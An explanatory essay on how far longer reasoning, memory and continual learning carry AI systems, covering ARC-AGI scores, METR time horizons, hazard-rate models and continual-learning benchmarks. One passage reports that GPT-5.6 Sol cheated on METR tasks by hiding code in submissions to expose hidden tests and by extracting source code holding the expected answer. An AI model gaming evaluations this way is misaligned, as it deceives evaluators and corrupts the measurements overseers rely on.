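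The network keeps a draft answer and a set of numbers that serve as a scratchpad. In each of up to 16 rounds, it updates the scratchpad several times, using the puzzle, the draft and the scratchpad's current contents, and then uses the updated scratchpad to improve the draft. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, the original set of puzzles, and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

Some general-purpose models do worse. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which Nvidia released in October 2026, scored 22.7% and 1.9% on the same two tests, according to ARC Prize's list, though the puzzles may not have been identical. But the puzzle-solving network can only take in and produce coloured grids, so it can't read a question in English or write a reply.

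CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is narrower still. Its 76,000 weights start at random values for every puzzle, and it trains for about 20 minutes on that puzzle alone before giving one answer. It solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1.

These networks have memory only within a task, but they show that a system can do well on a reasoning test by repeatedly improving its own work and still lack almost all the other abilities people associate with reasoning.

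### "Welcome to the AGI era"

According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." He told reporters there that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, although users could decide for themselves whether Astra met their definition.

ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone, but it had warned when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. TNW reports that ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote, "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

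ARC Prize also holds that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, where it has to decide for itself what to write down. Astra did not meet that requirement, and neither did GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3%.

That requirement is open to question. The people who tried the games could remember their thoughts from one move to the next, so in this respect the Provider Adapter puts the model in conditions closer to theirs than the standard harness does. TNW's headline also goes too far in crediting the harness rather than the model with the AGI number. The harness contributed memory features that any developer can use, and similar features took Sol only to 38.3%. The 99.9% is a fair measure of what Astra can do in these games with its normal memory, but it is much weaker evidence about work that doesn't resemble them.

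Other tests of Astra gave mixed results. OpenAI reported that it completed 72.6% of tasks on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for Sol. But TNW reported that Astra scored 61 on an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis, the same as Sol and five points below Claude Fable 5.1. Astra made up far fewer facts than Sol and did better on long office tasks, but it did worse on customer support for a bank, scientific programming, reasoning over long texts, and a set of tasks weighted by their economic value.

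In Artificial Analysis' coding tests, Astra ran in Codex, which retains the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations, as the Provider Adapter does. Astra scored 67, the same as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 and three points below Fable 5.1.

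## How far longer reasoning carries a system

Keeping its earlier reasoning helped Astra, presumably because most of its conclusions about the games were right. But a system that keeps its reasoning also keeps any mistakes in it, and in a three-day repair, a wrong conclusion on the first day can spoil everything that depends on it. How far a system gets by reasoning for longer therefore depends on how often it makes mistakes and how many of them it catches.

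### Sixty-nine steps or 693

Suppose a task takes *n* steps, a system gets each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake anywhere ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent of each other, the chance of finishing correctly is *pⁿ*. That chance falls to 50% when

*n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

A system that gets 99% of its steps right has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693. The second system scores less than one percentage point higher on a one-step test, but it can finish tasks ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that tests made of short tasks can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

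Catching mistakes has the same effect as making fewer of them. If a system gets 99% of its steps right and repairs nine out of ten mistakes before they do harm, only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting mistake, so the system again gets through 693 steps. In the billing repair, running the tests after each change catches many of the mistakes.

Memory supports long reasoning in part by preserving the evidence an agent needs to correct an early mistake. A poor summary can remove that evidence.

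A 50% chance of success is also too low for most purposes. To have a 99% chance of completing 69 steps, a system could make only about one lasting mistake per 6,900 steps.

### How METR measures the length of a task

Real work rarely divides into equal steps, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It has an AI agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

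A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long an agent can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them separately.

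Each task is self-contained, so the agent has to remember what it has done within the task but needs no memory of earlier ones. METR compares the agent with a new employee or freelancer who has never seen the project. Someone who has worked on the same billing program for years might need twenty minutes for what METR would count as a two-hour task. Time horizons therefore don't measure most of what persistent memory is supposed to add.

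### An agent with a half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation of METR's first results. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time, its success rate would fall exponentially as tasks get longer, and its 50% horizon would be its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

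Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next moment, given success so far, the hazard rate. If it is constant, the horizon for any success rate *q* follows from the 50% horizon:

*T_q* = *T*₅₀ × ln *q* / ln 0.5

If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon should be about a third (0.32) of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, had horizons of 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered this close enough, given the noisy data. But Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were generally between a sixth and a quarter of their 50% horizons, so success rates on shorter tasks were lower than a constant hazard predicts.

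People fit the model even worse. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate at twelve hours would be about 6%, but it was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but also that the result might come from averaging people of different ability.

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change as the task goes on:

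success rate = exp(−(*t* / λ)^κ)

Here *t* is the length of the task and λ sets the overall scale. The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and 0.37 for people. Larger models had lower hazards throughout but no lower κ. These results convinced Ord that the earlier hypothesis was probably wrong, as he wrote on 4 February in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

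The choice of curve matters most when the work has to be reliable. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the two formulas give:

| Required success rate | Longest task, constant hazard | Longest task, κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 13 minutes | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 8.7 minutes | 31 seconds |

According to Ord, METR's curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's but puts the 99% horizon about 20 times higher. Nobody can yet say which curve is right. METR (2026) estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with well under 1% of the tasks flawed.

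### Whether the hazard really falls

If the hazard, or the risk of failing at any given moment, did fall during a task, sustained reasoning would look very promising, since an agent that got through the first hours without failing would be increasingly likely to finish. But the success curve can't show that the hazard falls, because it compares different tasks and doesn't follow any one task from start to finish.

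Suppose that half of the tasks of any length are easy and half are hard, and that an agent's half-life is ten hours on the easy ones and one hour on the hard ones. On tasks of 2.6 hours, the agent solves 84% of the easy ones and 16% of the hard ones, or 50% overall. On tasks twice as long, a constant hazard seems to predict 25%, but the agent solves 70% of the easy ones and 3% of the hard ones, or 36% overall. The hazard appears to fall as tasks get longer, even though it is constant within every task.

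Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves like METR's can never rule out a hazard that rises within tasks, and proposes looking at repeated attempts instead. In the example, the chance that two attempts at the same 2.6-hour task both succeed is 36%, the same as the chance that one attempt at a 5.2-hour task succeeds. The two chances are equal whenever the hazard is constant within each task and the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. If two attempts at the shorter task both succeed more often than one attempt at the longer task, the hazard rises within tasks.

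Zhao applied the test to METR's records and found no model whose hazard clearly fell. In the older set of tasks, the hazard appeared to rise for all five leading models. The result was weaker in the newer set, where the hazard rose for three of the five leading models that Zhao could test on attempts made at different times. When Zhao used only tasks that people had actually timed, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise.

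Even a clear result would have two possible explanations. An agent's mistakes may accumulate as it works, or tasks that take people longer may be harder for AI systems than the extra time suggests. To tell these apart, researchers would have to test agents on shorter and longer versions of the same task.

### Eleven hours or 270

METR's horizons for the leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and then grew faster. The measurements have also become less precise. In January 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. By May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

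METR had a further problem measuring GPT-5.6 Sol in June because the model cheated. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40. Counting the attempts with cheating as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

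The estimates differ so much because few tasks are long enough to test such a model. The updated set described by METR (2026) contained 228 tasks, but only 31 took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. Results on a few tasks can therefore shift the overall estimate. The tasks also have automatic tests so that METR can score them with little effort, and an agent that works longer has more chances to find a weakness in the test. Measurements on longer tasks therefore depend more on somebody checking how the agent got its result.

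Equal multiples of the horizon may not mean equal progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI systems than 2-minute tasks. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to five hours. The 80% horizon is also ambiguous, as Jonas Moss explains in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026). An agent may solve a typical two-hour task 80% of the time and still solve far fewer than 80% of all two-hour tasks, because some are much harder than others. Moss estimates that the two meanings give horizons that differ by about a factor of ten.

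In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

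The formula for step reliability may explain why judgement is difficult. An agent that writes code can run it and see errors within seconds, so it catches many of its mistakes. An agent that designs a test for AI systems may not learn of a mistake until an expert reads the result. Kwa and colleagues noticed in 2025 that agents struggled when feedback was unclear or when they had to search for information.

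### Two hours of real research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how well agents do on the company's own researchers' work. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, they completed 35%, up from 13%.

If all the tasks had the same half-life, doubling a task's length would square the success rate, so 46% would fall to about 21%. It fell only to 35%, as we would expect if the tasks differ greatly in difficulty. OpenAI's breakdown by type of work shows that they do, and that the type of work made a bigger difference to success than doubling the length did. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

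In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such figures to argue that METR's measure greatly exaggerates what agents can do. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and that extrapolations from METR's data are 33 and 41 times higher. Part of the gap comes from differences between the people whose working times define task length. Naam accepts that an expert in a field may work up to ten times faster than METR's testers, so a task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes might take METR's testers more than two hours. Adjusting for a tenfold difference leaves a gap of three or four times, which the messiness of real work could easily explain.

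### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The formula for step reliability assumes that a mistake doesn't make the next one more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving models the plan and knowledge needed for a long task, so the models only had to carry out the steps. The models made more mistakes when their context window already contained mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but it was less severe when models could reason before answering.

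If the billing agent keeps every failed attempt in its window, the failures may make it less accurate, so a perfect record is less useful than it seems. A short note of what failed keeps the lesson but leaves out the faulty work, which may be one reason to prefer notes to a complete history.

Sinha and colleagues published their results in 2025, and the effect may be weaker in the reasoning models of late 2026. If mistakes still lead to more mistakes, that would explain the rising hazards Zhao reports, but so would harder tasks.

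Context rot, the decline in a model's performance as its input gets longer, occurs even when the text contains no mistakes. The leading models now find most facts planted in a long text, but their reasoning about those facts is harder to fix. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), Du and colleagues found that models solved fewer problems as the text grew longer, even when they could recite all the relevant passages. The problem persists, as Astra did worse than its predecessor at reasoning over long texts in Artificial Analysis' tests.

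More thinking can also make an answer worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema and colleagues gave models easy questions with irrelevant details. For example, they told a model that someone has an apple and an orange, added a probability that the apple was of a certain variety, and asked how many fruits the person has. Some models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer. Claude models tended to be distracted by the details, while OpenAI's models were more likely to mistake the question for a familiar problem.

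Those questions were designed to mislead, and the models tested are now more than a year old. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored best at its highest effort settings in the standard harness, but effort made little difference when it had better memory. Longer reasoning can evidently still fail to help, but these newer results don't suggest that it usually does harm.

### What more thinking can't see

A system can reason for days about text and still misread a picture that a child would understand. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested models on seven kinds of visual task that people find easy and found consistent weaknesses. It focuses on perception because many other tests also draw on language, knowledge and reasoning, and a model can sometimes infer part of the answer from the question's wording.

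Suppose the billing agent misreads a 3 as an 8 on a scanned invoice. The total will be wrong no matter how often the agent checks its arithmetic. Rereading the invoice may not help, because the same model is likely to misread the digit the same way. Catching nine mistakes out of ten requires a check that isn't prone to the same error, such as comparison with a second record of the payment.

Time horizons vary widely between kinds of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, partly because of poor perception. It put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Newer models are much better at using computers, but a long horizon in one kind of work is still weak evidence of a long horizon in another, and general capability requires competence in many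 kinds.

### Whether training creates the ability to reason

Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes successful lines of reasoning more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this gives a model new abilities or only makes it better at using those it already learned from its training text. If it adds no new abilities, longer reasoning cannot take a system beyond the ones it learned from that text.

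*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) provides the best-known evidence for that view. It compared models before and after reinforcement learning, counting a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with up to hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and often solved more problems. This suggests that the training mostly made existing solutions easier to find.

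However, so many attempts make a low success rate look impressive. A model that solves a problem only 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, and some of its correct answers may be lucky guesses. Later in 2025, Nvidia researchers trained a small model for much longer and on more varied problems. *ProRL*, their paper, reports that the trained model solved some problems that the original model failed every time. Training can apparently do more than bring out existing abilities, at least in small models.

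AI systems can solve some problems without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra on problems and required it to answer without writing out any steps. Its 50% horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes of human work, although the researchers call this a rough estimate because Astra solved nearly every problem in the set. They had earlier expected models to reach 30 minutes only at the end of the decade. These problems differ from METR's software tasks, so the difference between the two horizons wouldn't measure how much written reasoning adds.

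On long tasks, whether training creates an ability or brings out one the model already had matters less than it seems. Suppose training raises a model's accuracy on each step from 90% to 99%. The original model can match that on a single step if it gets two attempts. But on a task of 200 dependent steps, the trained model succeeds 13% of the time, and the original would need about 200 million attempts to have the same chance of succeeding once. Someone would also have to identify any attempt that succeeded.

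## Learning from experience across tasks

In METR's tests, an agent carries nothing over from earlier tasks, so it starts each one like a freelancer on the first day of a job. A freelancer who stays for six months usually gets much better at the job. Continual learning is the ability to improve like this after deployment without losing earlier abilities. People who call memory the last missing part of general capability usually mean continual learning, since agents already keep notes.

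### Saxophone lessons by letter

Dwarkesh Patel has made the best-known case that AI systems can't learn from experience across tasks. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he describes spending more than a hundred hours building AI tools for his podcast, to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these jobs. The bigger problem was that they didn't improve, while his human editors kept getting better by noticing what worked. A model could learn his taste during a session, after he had rewritten a few paragraphs, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended.

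Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each child away at her first mistake and giving the next child notes on what went wrong. Patel doubts that any notes would let a beginner play well on the first try.

Patel's saxophone analogy exaggerates the problem for much office work. No summary can teach a beginner to play, but a language model isn't a beginner at writing or programming. It is more like an experienced saxophonist who joins a new band and reads notes on its arrangements. Patel's other example shows a milder problem. Claude Code would often undo improvements he and the model had worked out together, because the compacted summary of their session left out the reasons for them. A better summary would have prevented this.

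Patel estimated that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would have disappeared. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person.

### Skills that nobody can rehearse

Patel restated the case in June 2026, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. By then developers were training models on huge numbers of tasks whose results a program can check. Patel argues that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that many copies of a model can attempt it repeatedly from the same starting point. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project, but Amazon would soon block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. Patel thinks this is one reason why computer use improved more slowly than programming, although the results of computer use are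 just as easy to check.

Developers can get around this by building replicas of common websites, and Patel expects AI systems to build them before long. But nobody can build a replica of an election, a lawsuit or a new company. The outcome may take years, and no one can repeat the process a thousand times to find out which decisions led to it. People learn to run a campaign, a case or a business from very few examples. By the figure Patel uses, models learn about a million times less efficiently than people during training.

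Optimists answer that a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so the finished model should be judged by how fast it learns within a session. If training on enough varied tasks made models good at this kind of learning, a model could learn a job in its context window. Patel says that employees often take six months to become worth their pay, and six months of experience might one day fit in a context window.

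As Patel says, it is an open question whether training generalises that far. Astra's success at unfamiliar games supports the optimists, but a game gives feedback after every move, while a political campaign may give no clear feedback until election day.

### When copies pool what they learn

Patel expects AI systems that can learn on the job to bring enormous change, because copies of a model could combine what they learn. One copy might work in a law firm and another in a warehouse, and the combined model would in effect be learning every job in the economy. In 2025 Patel wrote that such a system might quickly become a superintelligence even if nobody improved its algorithms further.

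In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel expects slower progress than he had before. He predicts that companies will release early versions of continual learning in 2026, that competitors will soon copy them, and that reaching human level may take another 5 to 10 years. He also expects diminishing returns from running more copies of an agent. If a problem comes up in one consulting job out of 10,000, a thousand agents that each do 100 jobs will together meet it about ten times. A million agents would mostly add experience of even rarer problems.

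Pooling experience across copies could still make up for slow learning. One reader replied to the December essay that a group of tens of thousands of copies might learn a skill sooner than a person even if it needed 1,000 times as much data, because the copies would gather the data in parallel. The reader conceded that this wouldn't work for learning to win a war, because the copies couldn't each be sent to fight a separate one.

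### A fact, a mistake and a skill

"Learning from experience" can mean at least three things, and the billing agent could do each of them. It could remember a fact, such as that the company stores refunds in cents. It could avoid repeating a mistake, such as lengthening the timeout. Or it could get better at finding timing faults, even in programs it has never seen.

An agent can retain a fact by storing a note. A note is usually enough to keep it from repeating a mistake too, provided the agent recognises when the note applies. A skill is harder to write down, and the students in Patel's saxophone example fail to pass it on. To find out whether an agent has gained a skill, a tester has to give it new problems that its stored facts don't answer and compare its performance with that of a copy that has had no experience.

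### Why new training overwrites old

The obvious way to give a model a lasting skill is to train its weights on its experience. But a network uses the same weights for many things, so this training can also make it worse at other tasks.

Suppose a tiny network has two weights, *a* and *b*, and its output for the inputs *x* and *y* is *ax* + *by*. With *a* = 5 and *b* = 5, it correctly answers 10 when both inputs are 1. Its developer then trains it on a new example where *x* is 1, *y* is 0 and the right answer is 9. Because *y* is 0, *b* has no effect on this answer, so training changes only *a*, raising it to 9. The network now gets the new example right, but it answers 14 to the old one.

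This is a small example of catastrophic forgetting. Training on both examples finds weights that fit both, *a* = 9 and *b* = 1, but training on the new example alone doesn't. This is why developers mix old data with new when they update a model, and a large model needs a lot of old data. Transformer reports that researchers first saw the effect in small networks more than 35 years ago, and that some evidence suggests larger language models forget more than smaller ones.

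The developer could instead freeze *a* to protect the old answer, but then the network could not learn the new one. Researchers call the ability to keep old knowledge "stability" and the ability to take in new knowledge "plasticity". In most methods, increasing one reduces the other.

### Training only a few slots

One way to ease the trade-off is to store new knowledge in weights that old knowledge hardly uses. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, use a model with a memory layer, a large table of slots of which only a few are active for any piece of text. Their method has three steps:

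1. Run the new text through the model and record which slots it activates.
2. Compare this with how often ordinary training text activates the same slots.
3. Train only the slots that the new text uses unusually heavily, and leave all other weights as they are.

The researchers taught the model new facts and then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a set of general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary training of all the weights and by 71% after low-rank adaptation, which trains only added weights. With the sparse method it fell by only 11%, although the model had learned just as much.

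An 11% loss is still a lot for a model that is supposed to learn every day. If each of ten updates caused an 11% loss, 31% of the original score would be left, although the losses might not compound so steadily. The experiment also tested the learning of facts, which a notes file can store without any forgetting. A follow-up, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), adds memory layers to existing models. It again found little forgetting, while full training taught the models less and badly damaged their performance on school mathematics problems. These results are good evidence that the method protects existing skills, but they don't establish that it can teach new ones.

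Google's *Nested Learning* (2025) addresses the same trade-off by letting different parts of a model learn at different speeds. Its Hope design starts with a small memory that can alter its own learning rule as it processes text. The memory's output passes through a chain of larger blocks, some of which update their weights after every short stretch of text and others only after long ones. The fast blocks can therefore take in new information while the slow ones keep older knowledge.

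*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay that surveys this work, describes an experiment in which models had to learn two rare languages, Manchu and then Kalamang, from material in the context window. An ordinary model largely lost the first language while learning the second, but a version with memory that updates at three speeds kept nearly all of it.

The largest Hope model had only 1.3 billion weights, though the researchers also added the multi-speed memory to an existing model with 8 billion weights. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the design probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". Liu added that people still have to prepare the training data, while a true continual learner would have to gather its own data and work out what problem it was solving.

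Weights that change for each customer are also expensive to run. A provider normally uses one set of weights to answer thousands of requests at once. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), Patel estimates that one large model must handle more than 2,400 requests at once to run efficiently, and that a private version with a single user could be over a hundred times less efficient. A large company could send enough requests to keep its own copy busy. For other customers, adding a small set of custom weights to a shared model would reduce the problem.

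### Writing down the lessons

Notes avoid both the forgetting and the expense. In a method called Reflexion, the model attempts a game or other task and receives the result. It then writes a short list of the rules it discovered, what worked, what failed and what to try next. The harness adds this list to the instructions for the next attempt, without changing the model's weights.

In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared Reflexion with other ways of carrying experience forward. They wrote 20 text games with hidden and often perverse rules, so a model can't succeed by relying on what it already knows. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Agents played each game five or ten times in a row. The table gives the average score over all attempts, scaled to make the games comparable, and the gain in average score from the first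 two or three attempts to the last two or three.

| What carries over to the next attempt | Kimi K3, average | Kimi K3, gain | Claude Opus 5, average | Claude Opus 5, gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.9 | +0.3 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Complete records of earlier attempts | 48.0 | +16.9 | 48.2 | +11.4 |
| Lessons from each attempt (Reflexion) | 40.4 | +14.8 | 48.8 | +11.6 |
| A bank of reasoning lessons (ReasoningBank) | 40.1 | +8.3 | 45.3 | +12.3 |
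| Routines taken from successes only (AWM) | 37.0 | +4.8 | 37.8 | +0.7 |
| A prompt and helper program rewritten each time (EvoTest) | 48.0 | +1.8 | 51.3 | +9.4 |
| Whatever the model keeps in a coding harness (OpenCode) | 50.2 | +17.1 | 53.8 | +21.3 |

Experience helped both models. With the best arrangement, they scored about 17 to 18 points higher on average than when they started afresh each time.

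Li and colleagues stress that complete records can beat summaries because a model can go back to the evidence when a conclusion turns out to be wrong. In a game about combining ingredients into gems, one failed mixture led an agent using EvoTest to write a rule against many other mixtures, including one that would have worked. But complete records clearly beat Reflexion only with Kimi K3, and the two methods were about equal with Opus 5. An agent that carries nothing over should show a gain of about zero, but Opus 5's gain in that condition was −5.1, so differences of a few points in this table mean little.

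Both models did best in the coding harness, where they could decide when to look up old results, run a calculation or check a plan.

The stronger models of late 2026 did better still. In the same harness, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 61.0 with a gain of 23.0, and GPT-6 Astra averaged 56.1 with a gain of 23.8. Li and colleagues report that top human players reached a higher peak than Opus 5.5, 84.3 against 80.1, but the human figure comes from selecting the people with the best peak scores, which favours them. Both models beat the top five people as a group on all three measures. That group peaked at 75.1, averaged 47.1 and gained 17.1.

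In half of these games, the characters, objects or layout change between attempts while the rules stay the same, so an agent has to apply an old rule to a new situation as well as remember facts. Agents tended to learn more slowly in those games, especially agents with weaker models. An agent could also learn a rule and still use it badly. In a game about a haunted inn, one agent worked out which rooms were safe for which guests, but failed to plan ahead and left a later guest without a safe room.

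### Practice on realistic work

Games with a few hidden rules are much simpler than a job. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on sequences of realistic problems in six fields, including software, disease forecasting and sales prediction. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with confusing names, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. The agent scores higher if it needs fewer searches, so remembering how the database works helps. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent learned becomes false.

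To separate learning from ability, the researchers also ran each system with no memory of earlier problems. They then calculated how much of the possible improvement experience had delivered:

gain = (*r*ₑ − *r*₀) / (*r*ₘₐₓ − *r*₀)

Here *r*ₑ is the average score with experience, *r*₀ is the average without it and *r*ₘₐₓ is the highest possible average. A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 15/60, or 25%.

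Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved the largest gain, 25.4%, simply by keeping the whole conversation in its context window. With a notepad instead, it gained 18.2%. A system called ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, gained only 8.6% with GPT-5.4 and cost the most to run. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context works better than purpose-built memory, but their figures don't support this in every case. With GPT-5.4, a system that automatically stores and retrieves memories gained 20.2%, compared with 20.1% for plain context.

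Many agents held on to early mistakes even when feedback contradicted them. They also learned almost nothing from a series of medical studies, where misleading correlations seem to have distracted them. The models date from early 2026. Newer ones did better in the games and would probably do better on these tasks too.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a harder test that appeared in October, contains 120 tasks from 89 professional roles. Each task has five linked assignments. In one task, an agent has to compare two versions of a computer chip's design, diagnose a bug in the older one, adapt the fixes, check their security, and write a notice for customers, reusing earlier results at each stage. An agent must pass each assignment to reach the next, and any it doesn't reach count as failures.

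With a hint and a second try after a first failure, the best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks.

These low scores are weak evidence of poor learning. An assignment has about 27 requirements on average, and an agent must meet every one to pass. If it had a 97% chance of meeting each, independently of the others, it would pass only 44% of the time, even if it remembered everything. The exam's creators note that running the same agent again with its memory reset before each task would isolate learning, but they didn't make that comparison. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) makes a similar comparison by having agents do 100 related subtasks both in order, adding to a store of skills as they go, and independently. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) applies the idea to machine-learning research, measuring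 how work on earlier problems changes an agent's starting point, its experiments and its final result.

### Better notes or changing weights

How much the shortfall matters depends partly on how well notes can make up for it. Suppose an agent has a context window of a million tokens and reserves half of it for the day's work. If it adds 2,000 tokens of essential notes each working day, the other half will take 250 working days to fill, or about a year. Longer documents can stay on disk until the agent needs them. Developers release new models several times a year, and each new model can use the old notes. General skill can therefore improve through new releases, while the notes hold what is specific to one workplace.

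Some prominent people think a solution of this kind, or one almost as simple, will be enough. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that there was "some evidence" that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems", according to Transformer. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks further scaling, without any special method, will produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

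Patel replies that a context window can't keep growing as a model learns from millions of users. People don't learn that way either, he says, but compress their experience, which helps them to generalise. He also thinks it wasteful that companies use 30% to 50% of their computing power to run models that learn nothing lasting from the work. The second point is about efficiency, but the first is a real limit on notes. A window can hold a year of notes from one company but not from the whole economy.

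*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that methods such as Hope could soon close the gap. On this view, models already have vast knowledge in their weights and excellent short-term learning in their context windows, and need only a way to transfer what they learn in the window into the weights. If so, their abilities could jump when someone builds it. According to the essay, however, nobody has shown that these methods work at the scale of a leading model. The results so far concern remembering languages and categories rather than getting better at a job.

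Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed hold the most radical position. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton objects to the term "continual learning" because, in his view, all learning is continual. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent has learned is an approximation that it has to keep updating. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" and says language models are about a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed have long experience, but they also have a commercial interest in this view because they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn constantly.

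The big world hypothesis is a good argument against a system that never changes. It is weaker against a model that keeps notes and gets new weights every few months, because both the notes and the new weights update the model's approximation of the world, though slowly.

Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, propose combining a long-term memory outside the model with occasional changes to its weights. New experience would first go into the memory, where the model could use it at once. Occasionally, while idle, the system would replay those memories and train the most general lessons into its weights. This seems the most sensible division of labour, since notes hold facts well and the risky changes to weights are saved for skills. It still depends on a safe way of changing the weights, which no one has demonstrated in a leading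 model with any of the methods above.

### A prediction for 2026

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would get "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. As of December, that hasn't happened in Patel's sense. In August, Patel still described it as a future development and repeated that AI systems can't do whole jobs as well as people if they only pass written notes from one session to the next. The leading companies' general models still don't update their weights from each customer's work.

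Some systems come closer to learning from experience. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has retrained its own model on users' sessions as often as every five hours. This improves the model for everyone, but it is different from an agent learning how one company works.

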